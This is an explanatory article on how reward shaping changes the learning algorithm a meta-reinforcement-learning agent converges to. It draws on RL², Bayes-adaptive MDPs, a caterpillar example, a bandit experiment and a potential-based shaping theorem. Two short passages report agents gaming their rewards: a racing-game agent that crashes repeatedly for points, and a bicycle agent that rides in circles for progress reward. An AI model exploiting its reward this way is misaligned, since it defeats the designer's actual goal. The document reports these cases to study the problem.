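# How reward shaping changes the algorithm a meta-learner converges to

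## Meta-learning, pseudo-rewards and the best possible learner

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In meta-reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent on many different tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones. They often add extra rewards during training, because the rewards they care about can come too rarely to train on. These extra rewards can change which way of learning scores best, so the trained agent may learn worse than it would have without them.

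The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward after each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.95 after one step and about 0.90 after two, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

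An agent usually starts without knowing its MDP and is slow to find a good policy. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wrote in *RL²* that the Atari agents of the time used nearly 40 days of non-stop play per game, compared with two hours for a human player. They attributed the gap largely to the lack of a good prior, so each new agent had to rebuild its knowledge of the world from nothing.

### Two loops

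Meta-reinforcement learning supplies that prior by training. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes it as two nested loops. The outer loop draws a task from a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and the probability of each. The inner loop adapts to that task for a limited time. The outer loop then uses the reward collected to adjust the inner loop's parameters, and draws another task. The outer loop is the meta-learner, and the inner loop it produces is the learned algorithm.

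The running example is a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, and training from scratch in each customer's home would be slow and could be dangerous. So the manufacturer trains the robot across many kitchens until it has a good routine for finding its way around a new one. This takes far more data up front than ordinary training. The routine may also do badly in a kitchen unlike those used in training.

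Duan and colleagues used a simple design for the two loops. Their agent is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory (its hidden state) that changes at every step. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag for whether the episode has ended. It then updates the hidden state and outputs probabilities for the next action. The weights stay fixed during a task, so the agent stores what it learns about a particular maze or slot machine in the hidden state, which carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. Between batches of tasks, a standard, rather slow reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights. The name RL² refers to this arrangement of one learner inside another.

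The outer algorithm maximises total reward across all of an agent's episodes in a task, which makes exploration worthwhile. In one of the team's experiments, the agent had to find a target in a random maze and could try the same maze more than once. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and then walk straight to the target in later ones.

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) arrived at much the same design in the same year. They tested it on bandit problems, the simplest tasks that involve exploration. A bandit has several arms, like a row of slot machines, and each arm pays out with its own unknown probability. The agent must split a fixed number of pulls between finding the good arm and using it. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, froze its weights, and tested it on 300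 new ones. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known hand-written algorithms. That result averages the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, so it shows the method at its best. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, as it should if the network is learning within the task.

They also trained on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities sum to 1, so pulling either arm gives information about both. Standard bandit algorithms cannot use that link, and the experiment was meant to show that a learned algorithm can. The algorithm a meta-learner produces depends on the tasks it trains on.

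The learner that meta-learning produces also depends on how well the outer algorithm searches. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with Gittins indices, a 1979 method that is provably the best possible for a closely related kind of bandit. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 6.7 and Gittins 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, collecting 438.9 to Gittins's 463.7. The team then trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it matched Gittins. The network could therefore represent the better algorithm, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. A meta-learner can end up with a poor learner because its search falls short in this way, which is a separate problem from a changed reward that makes a different algorithm optimal.

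Recent work still uses this design. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues score a meta-learned policy by its total return over its first few attempts at a new task, and use a variant of RL² as their baseline. They add that most work in the field sticks to toy problems because large and varied sets of tasks are expensive to make. The design also applies to language-model agents. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the model's weights stay fixed at test time, and the transcript in its context window serves the same purpose as the hidden state in RL².

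### What "best" means for a learner

For a single known MDP, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Defining the best learning algorithm is a little more complicated, because the algorithm starts without knowing its task and changes its behaviour as it learns more.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) includes the agent's experience in the state by pairing its physical state with the full history of states, actions and rewards it has seen so far. A policy for this enlarged problem maps the pair to an action. It is therefore a learning algorithm, a rule for what to do next given everything that has happened. RL² fits this description, with its hidden state as a compressed history.

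The enlarged problem's transition probabilities and rewards are averages over the tasks the agent might be in. The weights in the average start as those of the task distribution, and Bayes' rule updates them after each step. Tasks that made the latest observation likely gain weight, and tasks that rule it out drop to zero. The result is again an MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. Other papers often replace the raw history with the agent's current beliefs about the task, and *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls the pair of state and belief a hyper-state. In simple cases the agent needs to remember much less than the full history. For a bandit with win-or-lose payouts and independent arms, it only needs the number of wins and losses on each arm.

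Now "the best learner" has an exact meaning. Write the expected return of a learning algorithm A as

J(A) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where the r's are the rewards A collects from its first step in a new task, and the expectation runs over tasks from the task distribution and over chance within each task. The Bayes-optimal algorithm is the A that makes J(A) as large as possible. Since the sum starts at the first step, mistakes made while learning count in full. The Bayes-optimal algorithm gathers information when the later gain is worth the price and otherwise leaves it alone. It may never find out what the best policy for its task would have been.

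Regret, a common measure of an algorithm's performance, is the expected reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. For bandits, Wang and colleagues compute it by adding up, over all pulls, the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of the chosen arm. Even the Bayes-optimal algorithm, which has the lowest possible regret on average over the tasks, has some. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever arm it pulls first has an even chance of being the worse one, so its expected loss on that pull is 0.25.

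Computing this algorithm exactly is feasible only for small problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether meta-training finds it on such problems. They trained recurrent networks on 10 prediction tasks and 4 two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long with a known exact solution. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal solutions, and separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. A gap can remain on harder tasks, as with Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandit, but the result supports treating the Bayes-optimal algorithm as the one that meta-training approaches.

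### The caterpillar

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed always gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has no food in 90% of areas and gives a reward of 150 per step in the other 10%. Moving between the plants has a penalty of 5, and the caterpillar can only find out whether the bush has food by going there and trying to eat. The discount factor is 0.95.

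If the caterpillar stays on the weed forever, its return is 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420.

Suppose it goes to look instead. With probability 0.1 it finds food and stays, which from that moment is worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000. With probability 0.9 it gets nothing on that step, pays 5 to go back on the next one, and then eats weed for good. From the moment it tries the bush, the expected return is

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (−5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

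The trip over gives a reward of −5 and delays all later rewards by one step, so the whole plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600. This is more than 420, so the Bayes-optimal algorithm explores first.

The explorer does better only on average. In the nine areas out of ten where the bush is bare, it ends up with about 351 and would have done better to stay put. In the tenth it gets 2,845. Regret is the loss compared with a caterpillar that knew its area from the start, and so stayed on the weed in the bare areas and went straight to the bush in the rich ones. The explorer's regret averages 62.5, and that of the caterpillar that never moves averages 242.5. The difference is 180, the same as the difference between their average totals of 600 and 420.

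The best learner also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, staying is worth 105 and exploring only about 100.5, so the best learner for an impatient caterpillar never visits the bush.

Checking the bush is worthwhile only because the caterpillar can change its mind afterwards. Lidayan and colleagues also consider an agent that picks the best fixed plan given its current beliefs. Moving to the bush and staying there regardless of what it finds is worth 280, shuttling back and forth is worth −100, and staying on the weed is worth 420. So this agent stays on the weed and never learns anything about the bush. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many standard reinforcement learning algorithms behave roughly like this, which is one reason designers give their agents extra reward for exploring.

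### Adding to the reward

A pseudo-reward, or shaping term, is a reward that a designer adds to the true reward (the one the designer cares about) to guide training. Adding pseudo-rewards is called reward shaping. The agent receives some pseudo-rewards for gaining information, such as a bonus for visiting a state it has rarely seen. It receives others for being somewhere promising, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal.

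The usual reason is sparse reward. Zintgraf and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for treasure in tall grass. It can search the grass directly or first climb a mountain from which the treasure is visible. Climbing is the better strategy, but it brings no reward by itself, so the meta-learner gets evidence for it only if, during training, an agent happens to climb, spot the treasure and then walk to it. Zintgraf and colleagues call this search among ways of learning meta-exploration, to distinguish it from exploration within a single task, and found that existing methods often failed to discover the climbing strategy. Beck and colleagues describe a similar problem for the robot chef. It can't learn to cook until it has found the ingredients, and it has no reason to look for them until finding them leads to a cooked meal. A small reward for each cupboard opened would encourage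 it to start looking.

In symbols, a designer who adds a term F replaces J(A) with the shaped objective

J′(A) = E[ (r₁ + F₁) + γ(r₂ + F₂) + γ²(r₃ + F₃) + … ]

and the meta-learner maximises that. In the setting that Lidayan and colleagues analyse, only the meta-learner receives the pseudo-reward, and the history that the learned algorithm works from contains true rewards alone. By the time anyone uses the agent the extra payments have stopped. Their effect on the weights remains.

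Designers hope that a shaping term will speed up training without changing the goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, defines shaping similarly, as something that helps without substantially altering the optimal policy. It also warns that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit. In a well-known case that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016, an agent in a racing game was trained on points. It learned to crash repeatedly because that scored well, although the aim was to come first.

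For a single task, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of shaping never changes the optimal policy. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds to each reward the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Any other added term can change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the task.

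That theorem concerns policies for one MDP, whereas a meta-learner chooses among learning algorithms. The caterpillar example shows how a seemingly harmless bonus can change which algorithm is best. Suppose a designer wants half-trained caterpillars to wander less between the plants, and adds a bonus for every step spent eating on the weed. With a bonus of 10, staying is worth 620 under the shaped objective and exploring about 754, so exploring is still best. With a bonus of 50, staying is worth 1,420 and exploring about 1,372, so the best learner under the shaped objective never looks at the bush. Its true return is 420, when 600 was available.

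Training would not have failed in that case, because a perfect meta-learner would produce exactly this caterpillar, and more training would only make it more settled on its weed. Lidayan and colleagues got a comparable result in an actual training run on a two-armed bandit. So the question for any term a designer adds to the reward is which learner is best under the new reward.

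## How a bonus for repeating a success produces over-exploitation

The shaped objective splits into two sums. Write B(A) for the expected discounted pseudo-reward that a learning algorithm A collects over a task:

B(A) = E[ F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … ]

Then

J′(A) = J(A) + B(A)

which is the true return plus the expected pseudo-reward. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm C on true return. C overtakes it under the shaped objective when

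B(C) − B(A) > J(A) − J(C)

So C has to collect enough extra pseudo-reward to make up for the true reward it loses. A bonus that both algorithms collect equally cannot change their ranking, however large it is.

In the caterpillar example, most of the bonus cancels in this way. With a bonus of b for every step spent eating on the weed, the caterpillar that never moves collects 20b. The explorer returns to the weed after three steps away in nine areas out of ten, so it collects about 15.4b on average. The explorer's true return is 180 higher, so the caterpillar that never moves scores better only when 4.6b exceeds 180. The threshold is a bonus of just over 39, nearly twice the reward of 21 for the food itself.

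Designers usually multiply a pseudo-reward by a weight λ, so that the objective becomes J(A) + λB(A). A larger weight can never raise the true return of the best algorithm. To see why, let A be the best algorithm at weight λ and A⁺ the best at some larger weight λ⁺. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

J(A) + λB(A) ≥ J(A⁺) + λB(A⁺)

J(A⁺) + λ⁺B(A⁺) ≥ J(A) + λ⁺B(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ⁺ − λ)(B(A⁺) − B(A)) ≥ 0, so A⁺ collects at least as much pseudo-reward as A. The first line then implies that A⁺'s true return is no higher than A's. Shaping can't raise the true return of a perfect meta-learner and might lower it, so any benefit has to come from faster or more reliable training.

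### The bandit experiment

Lidayan and colleagues used a two-armed bandit to test a bonus for repeating a success. The task was the "easy" version of several bandits with linked payouts that Wang and colleagues had used. One arm pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which arm is better is random in each new task. Lidayan and colleagues gave their agent 10 pulls per task, compared with 100 in Wang and colleagues' version.

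The agent is a recurrent network in the style of RL². At each step it receives the last arm it pulled, the payout, and the number of pulls left, then chooses the next arm. The outer algorithm is A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy together with an estimate of its expected return. It adjusts the network to maximize reward over the 10 pulls, with a discount factor of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues kept the default settings of an existing software package except for the number of pulls.

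They compared three ways of rewarding the meta-learner, with 10 training runs of each from different random seeds.

1. In the first condition A2C received the true reward alone.
2. In the second, it also received a bonus at every step, equal to the number of times the agent had so far pulled the first arm that paid out. If the first pull wins and the agent keeps pulling that arm, the bonuses are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10.
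3. The third condition used the same count as a potential. The pseudo-reward was 0.8 times the new count minus the old count, and the potential dropped to zero at the last pull.

The reason for favouring the first winner came from the unshaped runs. An untrained agent picks arms roughly at random, so it nearly always tries both. Without shaping, A2C learned only gradually to produce agents that try fewer arms. Lidayan and colleagues took this to mean that the meta-learner initially overestimates the value of information from the other arm. A reward for staying with the first winner should correct that overestimate sooner.

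The two measures tracked over training were the average number of arms the agent tried per task and its regret. Regret here is 0 for an agent that always pulls the good arm and 4 for one that chooses at random.

With the potential, A2C learned to exploit more quickly than without shaping, regret fell sooner, and training still converged to the optimal strategy. With the direct bonus, training converged on an agent that exploited too heavily and never reached the optimal regret. Lidayan and colleagues explain the difference by the tasks in which the bad arm happens to be the first to give a reward. In those tasks, the agent gets the highest shaped return by pulling the bad arm until the end, regardless of later rewards. The potential version avoids this because the agent loses, by the end of the task, whatever it gained from a higher count. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in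 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists this condition as both necessary and sufficient for keeping the best algorithm unchanged.

The three conditions shared a network, a training algorithm and a set of tasks, so the comparison isolates the reward well. But it covers only one bandit and one bonus, at a single size. The two measures are averages, and the explanation for the high regret is an argument about which behaviour scores best. The bandit is small enough to check that argument by hand.

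### The best learner for the true reward

None of the figures in this calculation come from Lidayan and colleagues. They follow from the payout probabilities and the 10-pull limit.

At the start, each arm is equally likely to be the good one. A win is nine times as likely on the good arm as on the bad one, so one win moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in that arm's favour. A loss on the same arm then moves them back to 1:1, and a second loss moves them to 1:9. A loss on one arm shifts the odds exactly as a win on the other does.

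Both arms are therefore equally informative, so the agent never has to pull the arm it thinks is worse in order to learn. The Bayes-optimal rule is to pull whichever arm is more likely to be the good one. Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proved that this rule is optimal whenever the two payout distributions are known and only their assignment to the arms is in doubt. The rule is not optimal for bandits in general. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, point out that looking only one pull ahead usually fails because it ignores the value of the remaining pulls.

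The expected regret takes a few lines. The chance that the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the bad arm is

- 0.5 on the first pull,
- 0.1 on the second and third,
- 0.028 on the fourth and fifth,
- below 0.01 on every pull after that.

Over 10 pulls, the agent chooses the bad arm about 0.78 times on average. Each of those choices reduces expected reward by 0.8, so the expected regret is about 0.62. Most of that regret comes from the first pull, which has an unavoidable 50% chance of landing on the bad arm.

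### The best learner with the bonus

With the direct bonus, once an arm has paid out, every further pull of it raises the count by 1. On any step where the agent pulls the other arm, its bonus is therefore at least 1 lower than if it had stayed with the first arm to pay out, while the most it can gain in true reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Staying throughout gives a higher total of reward and bonus on every such step and no less on the others, so it is the better policy for any discount factor and after any run of losses.

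Staying on the bad arm would still give the higher shaped return even if the agent knew the arm was bad. The optimal policy under the shaped reward can therefore ignore accurate information about the arms.

Before the first win there is no bonus, so the agent does best to pull the arm most likely to win. This means switching after a loss, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. Losing pulls on the arm that eventually wins count towards the later total, but this incentive is too small to change the choice. The optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore alternates between the arms until one wins, then pulls that arm until the task ends.

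This agent, which is optimal for the shaped reward, ends up on the bad arm in about 6% of tasks, mostly because of a lucky first pull. In 5% of tasks, it starts with the bad arm, wins, and stays for all 10 pulls, for a regret of 8, compared with an average of 4 for an agent choosing at random. Averaged over all tasks, the shaped-reward agent's regret is about 0.90, 45% more than the Bayes-optimal agent's 0.62.

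The gap looks smaller when measured in reward. The Bayes-optimal agent averages 8.38 and the shaped optimum averages 8.10, out of the 9 available to an agent that knows the good arm from the start. Sticking with the first success is usually right in this bandit, since an arm that wins on the first pull is the good one 90% of the time.

The gap in regret grows with the length of the task, however. Each additional pull adds about 0.05 to the shaped optimum's regret, because in 6% of tasks it is still on the wrong arm. The Bayes-optimal agent has almost stopped making mistakes by the tenth pull. With the 100 pulls that Wang and colleagues used, the regret would be about 5.3 for the shaped optimum and 0.63 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

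The other measure, the number of arms tried, distinguishes the two agents much less clearly. The shaped optimum tries a second arm only if its first pull loses, so it averages 1.5 arms. The Bayes-optimal agent averages between 1.56 and 1.60, depending on what it does when the odds are even. A reader who saw only the 1.5 average could easily mistake the shaped agent for one that had learned to stop exploring at the right time.

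In this bandit, a designer who cares only about the total payout and prefers more to less has no reason to choose the shaped optimum, even if they dislike risk. Chen and colleagues proved that pulling the arm more likely to pay out maximises expected utility for any utility that rises with the total payout. This strategy also maximises the chance of reaching any given number of wins.

### What counts as over-exploitation

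An algorithm over-exploits when it settles on an option sooner or more firmly than the Bayes-optimal algorithm for the same task distribution would. In this bandit, the problem is settling too firmly. After a win on the first pull, both agents correctly prefer the winning arm, and their choices differ only once that arm starts to lose.

Over-exploitation has to be judged against the best learner for the same tasks, because the same behaviour can be right for other tasks. If the bad arm never produced a win, one win would prove that an arm was the good one, and the Bayes-optimal agent would also stay with it through any number of losses. The agent in the experiment acts as if this were the case, although bad arms often produced wins in its training tasks.

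A repetition bonus could also discourage exploration when the arms are independent. Pulling one arm then gives no information about the other, so an agent may need to give up some reward to find out whether the other is better. The experiment doesn't test this because its arms are linked and its agents get equally good information whichever arm they pull.

### Smaller bonuses

The bonus in the experiment may have been too large, and a smaller one might do no harm. Lidayan and colleagues did not rescale it, reasoning that it was already of the same order of magnitude as the true reward. But an agent that wins on its first pull and never leaves the arm collects bonuses of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 over the task, against a true reward of at most 10. With the discount factor of 0.8, the two totals are about 17 and 4.5.

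To test this, let each count be worth λ instead of 1, and take an agent that has pulled one arm three times and seen a win, a loss and a loss. (The same three outcomes make a convenient test of a trained agent.) The odds that this arm is the good one are now 1:9. Its chance of paying out on the fourth pull is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

and the other arm's chance is 0.82. Switching therefore gains 0.64 in true reward on that pull.

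Staying raises the count by one for the rest of the task. With no discounting, the agent receives the extra λ on the fourth pull and each of the six after it, 7λ in total.

Since the two arms are equally informative, the agent learns the same amount whether it stays or switches. After staying, it can follow any plan it would have followed after switching by treating a win on one arm as equivalent to a loss on the other. So staying is better under the shaped objective exactly when 7λ is more than 0.64, which means λ must be above about 0.091. The experiment used λ = 1, about eleven times that threshold.

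Discounting raises the threshold because it makes later bonuses worth less. With A2C's discount factor of 0.8, one extra count from the fourth pull onwards is worth about 3.95λ, and the choice changes at λ ≈ 0.16, which is still only about a sixth of the bonus in the experiment.

The same comparison applies at every later pull. The threshold rises as the task nears its end because fewer pulls remain on which to collect the extra count, so the effect of the bonus is graded. The table assumes no discounting and covers an agent that wins on its first pull and then loses every later pull of that arm.

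| Bonus per count (λ) | Losses in a row before the best algorithm leaves the arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 (the odds are even after one) |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 or more | never leaves |

A small bonus raises regret only slightly. With λ = 0.1, the best algorithm under the shaped reward makes only one kind of mistake: it stays with the same arm on the fourth pull after a win, a loss and a loss. Lidayan and colleagues prove that an algorithm's shortfall against the Bayes-optimal one is the expected sum of what it gives up at each choice. This sequence comes up in 4.5% of tasks and the mistake gives up 0.64 each time, so regret rises by about 0.03, from 0.62 to 0.65. A designer might reasonably accept that in exchange for faster training, but the learned algorithm will need more evidence than it should before it gives up on an early success.

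A bonus weight that is harmless in short tasks can change the best algorithm in longer ones. With 100 pulls and no discounting, the extra count at the fourth pull would bring a bonus on 97 pulls, and the threshold would fall to about 0.007. Discounting limits this effect. With a discount factor of 0.8, an extra count can never be worth more than 5λ, so the threshold stays above 0.128 however long the task is.

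The other feature is the running count. With it, each repetition keeps adding to the agent's bonus until the task ends. A flat bonus would instead add λ only once for each pull of the first winner, and λ would have to reach 0.64 to change the agent's choice after a win followed by two losses.

### Why more training does not help

A meta-learner can also produce an agent with high regret because it has not trained long enough or has searched badly, as with Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandit. This failure can look the same on a plot of regret as over-exploitation caused by the bonus, but the two need opposite remedies.

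In the bandit experiment, the same network, trained by the same A2C on the same tasks, reached the optimal strategy when the count was used as a potential. So neither the network's capacity nor A2C's search caused the over-exploitation. The direct bonus changed the objective, and the hand calculation shows that the best algorithm for the new objective never leaves the first arm that succeeds.

When an agent is undertrained, more tasks or a better optimiser should raise the true return, because the training objective matches the designer's goal. With the direct bonus, the objective and the goal favour different actions at the choices that matter. If A2C happened to produce, partway through training, an agent that drops its first winner after two losses, that agent would have the lowest possible regret. But its shaped return would be lower than that of an agent that stays, so further training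 would push it towards staying, and a stronger optimiser would get there sooner.

The agent cannot correct its over-exploitation after training because it never observed the bonus and so cannot detect its removal. When the arm it has been pulling loses four times in a row, its memory holds the evidence for switching, but the rule it learned in training is to pull the same arm again.

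## The condition that leaves the best learner unchanged

In the bandit experiment, the pull count was harmful as a direct bonus but not as a potential, because a potential adds the same total reward over a task for every algorithm.

The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress on the way. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recounts, the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward again and again. That failure prompted Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem. With Φ(s) for the potential of state s, a move from s to s′ brings the pseudo-reward

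F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds reward when the agent moves to a state with higher potential Φ and subtracts reward when it moves back. An agent that returns to s after n steps collects a discounted shaping total of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) by any route, so a loop gives no more shaping reward than waiting at s for n steps.

If the potential is bounded, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. Shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

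### Potentials on histories

A potential on physical states is no use in the bandit. The agent faces the same two arms at every pull, so both choices lead to the same state and bring the same pseudo-reward. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the whole history. Write h₀ for the start of the task, before the agent has acted, and hₜ for everything it has observed by step t. The pseudo-reward at step t is

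Fₜ = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Lidayan and colleagues call a term of this form a BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF. The potential φ can be the pull count from the experiment, the number of different states the agent has visited, or any other measure of what it has learned. Kim and colleagues proposed such potentials in 2015 for one Bayesian learning method, but according to Lidayan and colleagues they did not prove that the 1999 theorem carries over.

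According to Lidayan and colleagues' theorem, a pseudo-reward leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, whatever the tasks, if and only if it has this form.

### How the terms cancel

To prove the first half, take one task and write φₜ for φ(hₜ). The shaped return is

(r₁ + γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(r₂ + γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(r₃ + γφ₃ − φ₂) + …

The first bracket contributes +γφ₁. The second bracket, multiplied by γ, contributes −γφ₁, and the two cancel. In the same way γ²φ₂ cancels against the third bracket, and so on. After n steps the total is

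true return − φ₀ + γⁿφₙ

With a bounded potential, the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. For γ = 0.95 and a potential that never exceeds 100, it is below 0.004 after 200 steps. In a task without end, therefore,

J′(A) = J(A) − E[φ₀]

The agent has not acted when the task starts, so the initial potential φ₀ can't depend on its learning algorithm. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every algorithm's return, and the algorithm with the highest true return also has the highest shaped return.

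In a task that ends after 10 pulls, the potential must also drop to zero at the last step. The table shows this rule applied to two agents in the bandit, with γ = 0.8. Both win on their first pull, but one stays with that arm to the end and the other leaves it after the third pull.

| Pull | Count if it stays | Pseudo-reward | Count if it leaves | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
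| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 7 | −0.4 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.6 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 9 | −0.8 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 10 | set to 0 | −9 | set to 0 | −3 |
| Discounted total | | 0 | | 0 |

The shaping reward gives the agent 1 each time its count rises by one. It subtracts a fifth of the current count on every pull before the last, and the whole count on the last pull. The earlier deductions exactly make up for the delay before the final one, so the shaping reward leaves the agent no better or worse off, whatever its count.

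The same cancellation works from any point in the task. After a history hₜ, the remaining shaped return is the remaining true return minus φ(hₜ), which the agent can no longer change. So the best next action is the same with and without shaping after every history, even one that a good agent would rarely reach. *Reward Shaping* proves this for ordinary tasks of fixed length by working backwards from the last step.

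### Why other terms fail for some tasks

To prove the other half of the theorem, Lidayan and colleagues follow Ng, Harada and Russell and construct a task in which a shaping term that violates the condition changes which action is best. The agent starts in a state with two actions. Action a leads directly to a resting state, where the reward is 0 forever. Action b leads to another state and from there to the same resting state. The agent has no choices after the first move.

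Let P be the discounted total of pseudo-rewards that follows action a, and P + Δ the total that follows action b. With a potential-based term, both totals are −φ₀, so Δ is zero. With a term that is not potential-based at this choice, Δ is nonzero. If the true reward is r for action b and r + Δ/2 for action a, adding the pseudo-rewards reverses which action has the higher total.

| | Action a | Action b |
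|---|---|---|
| True return | r + Δ/2 | r |
| Shaped return | r + Δ/2 + P | r + Δ + P |

If Δ is positive, action a is better by Δ/2 on true return and worse by Δ/2 on shaped return. If Δ is negative, the reverse is true. The task has only one possible MDP, so the agent has nothing to learn. It picks the wrong action because the shaped reward favours that action.

As written, the proof has two gaps. First, it computes the pseudo-rewards as if action a gave a reward of 0, although the construction gives it a reward of r + Δ/2. This matters only for terms that depend on rewards. For example, adding a tenth of the true reward increases every return by 10% and keeps the ranking the same, but the added term is not a difference of bounded potentials. *A Unified Framework* allows for this exception in the 1999 theorem, where the potential form is necessary only up to a positive rescaling of the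 reward. Second, the constructed task starts at the step where the term breaks the potential form, so the proof doesn't cover terms that break it only later.

The bandit bonus depends on which arm gave the first reward, so the written proof doesn't cover it. The evidence for this case is the hand calculation, in which the bonus made it optimal to stay on an arm that was almost certainly bad.

Even a complete proof would not show that every other shaping term does harm on every set of tasks. The exploring caterpillar was still the best learner with a bonus of 10 for eating on the weed, but not with a bonus of 50. The smaller bonus is safe because of the particular rewards in that example, so a designer who doesn't know the tasks' rewards in advance can't count on a small bonus being safe.

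The bound on the potential also does more work than it seems to. Lidayan and colleagues define a BAMPF with any real-valued potential, and without a bound that definition excludes nothing. Each history has only one predecessor, so a designer can take any term at all and solve for a potential step by step:

φ(hₜ) = (Fₜ + φ(hₜ₋₁))/γ

For the direct bonus in the bandit, this gives a final potential of about 158 for the agent that stays and about 99 for the one that leaves after three pulls. No starting value can bring both to zero. A simpler test doesn't use potentials. A term is safe if its discounted sum over a task is the same whatever the agent does and whatever happens to it.

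### What a constant shift preserves

Since every algorithm's return falls by the same amount, shaping preserves their whole ranking, not just which one is best. This matters because a meta-learner searches only the algorithms that a network of its size can represent, and a small network may be unable to represent the Bayes-optimal one. The best algorithm it can represent is still the same with and without shaping.

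Lidayan and colleagues also prove (Corollary A.1) that an algorithm within ε of the best shaped return is within ε of the best true return, and vice versa. For example, if training stops when the agent's shaped return is 0.1 below the optimum, its true return is also 0.1 below the optimum.

The potential may even use information the agent doesn't have. In a simulator, the designer knows which arm is good and could set the potential to 1 after a pull of the good arm and to 0 after a pull of the bad one. The shaping rewards in each task still sum to minus that task's starting potential. The training process draws the task before the agent acts, so the average starting potential is the same for every algorithm. The best algorithm is therefore still the Bayes-optimal one, which has to find the good arm from payouts alone. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) makes a related extension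 for ordinary training, letting potentials depend on an arbitrary set of variables.

### The same discount in shaping and in training

The cancellation works only if the γ in the pseudo-reward equals the γ that the outer algorithm uses to add up rewards. Suppose the designer shapes with γ′ and trains with γ. The total is then

true return − φ₀ + (γ′ − γ)(φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …)

The last part is the direct bonus again, multiplied by the difference between the two discount factors.

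It is easy to leave out the discount by mistake and reward the plain change in the potential, which amounts to setting γ′ = 1. In the bandit, each pull of the first winner then adds 1 to the reward immediately, and the last pull subtracts that 1 without adjusting for discounting. Discounted back to the fourth pull, the subtraction is only 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, so pulling the first winner again brings a net bonus of about 0.74. After a win and two losses, switching arms gains only 0.64 in true reward, so the best algorithm under the shaped reward stays for one more pull than it should.

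The opposite mismatch discourages staying. If A2C trained without discounting while the designer kept 0.8 in the pseudo-reward, the totals would be the sums of the columns in the table, −9 for the agent that stays and −4.8 for the agent that leaves. After a win on the first pull, staying on the second would lose 1.6 in pseudo-reward over the rest of the task and gain 0.64 in true reward, so the agent would do better to leave the arm that had just rewarded it.

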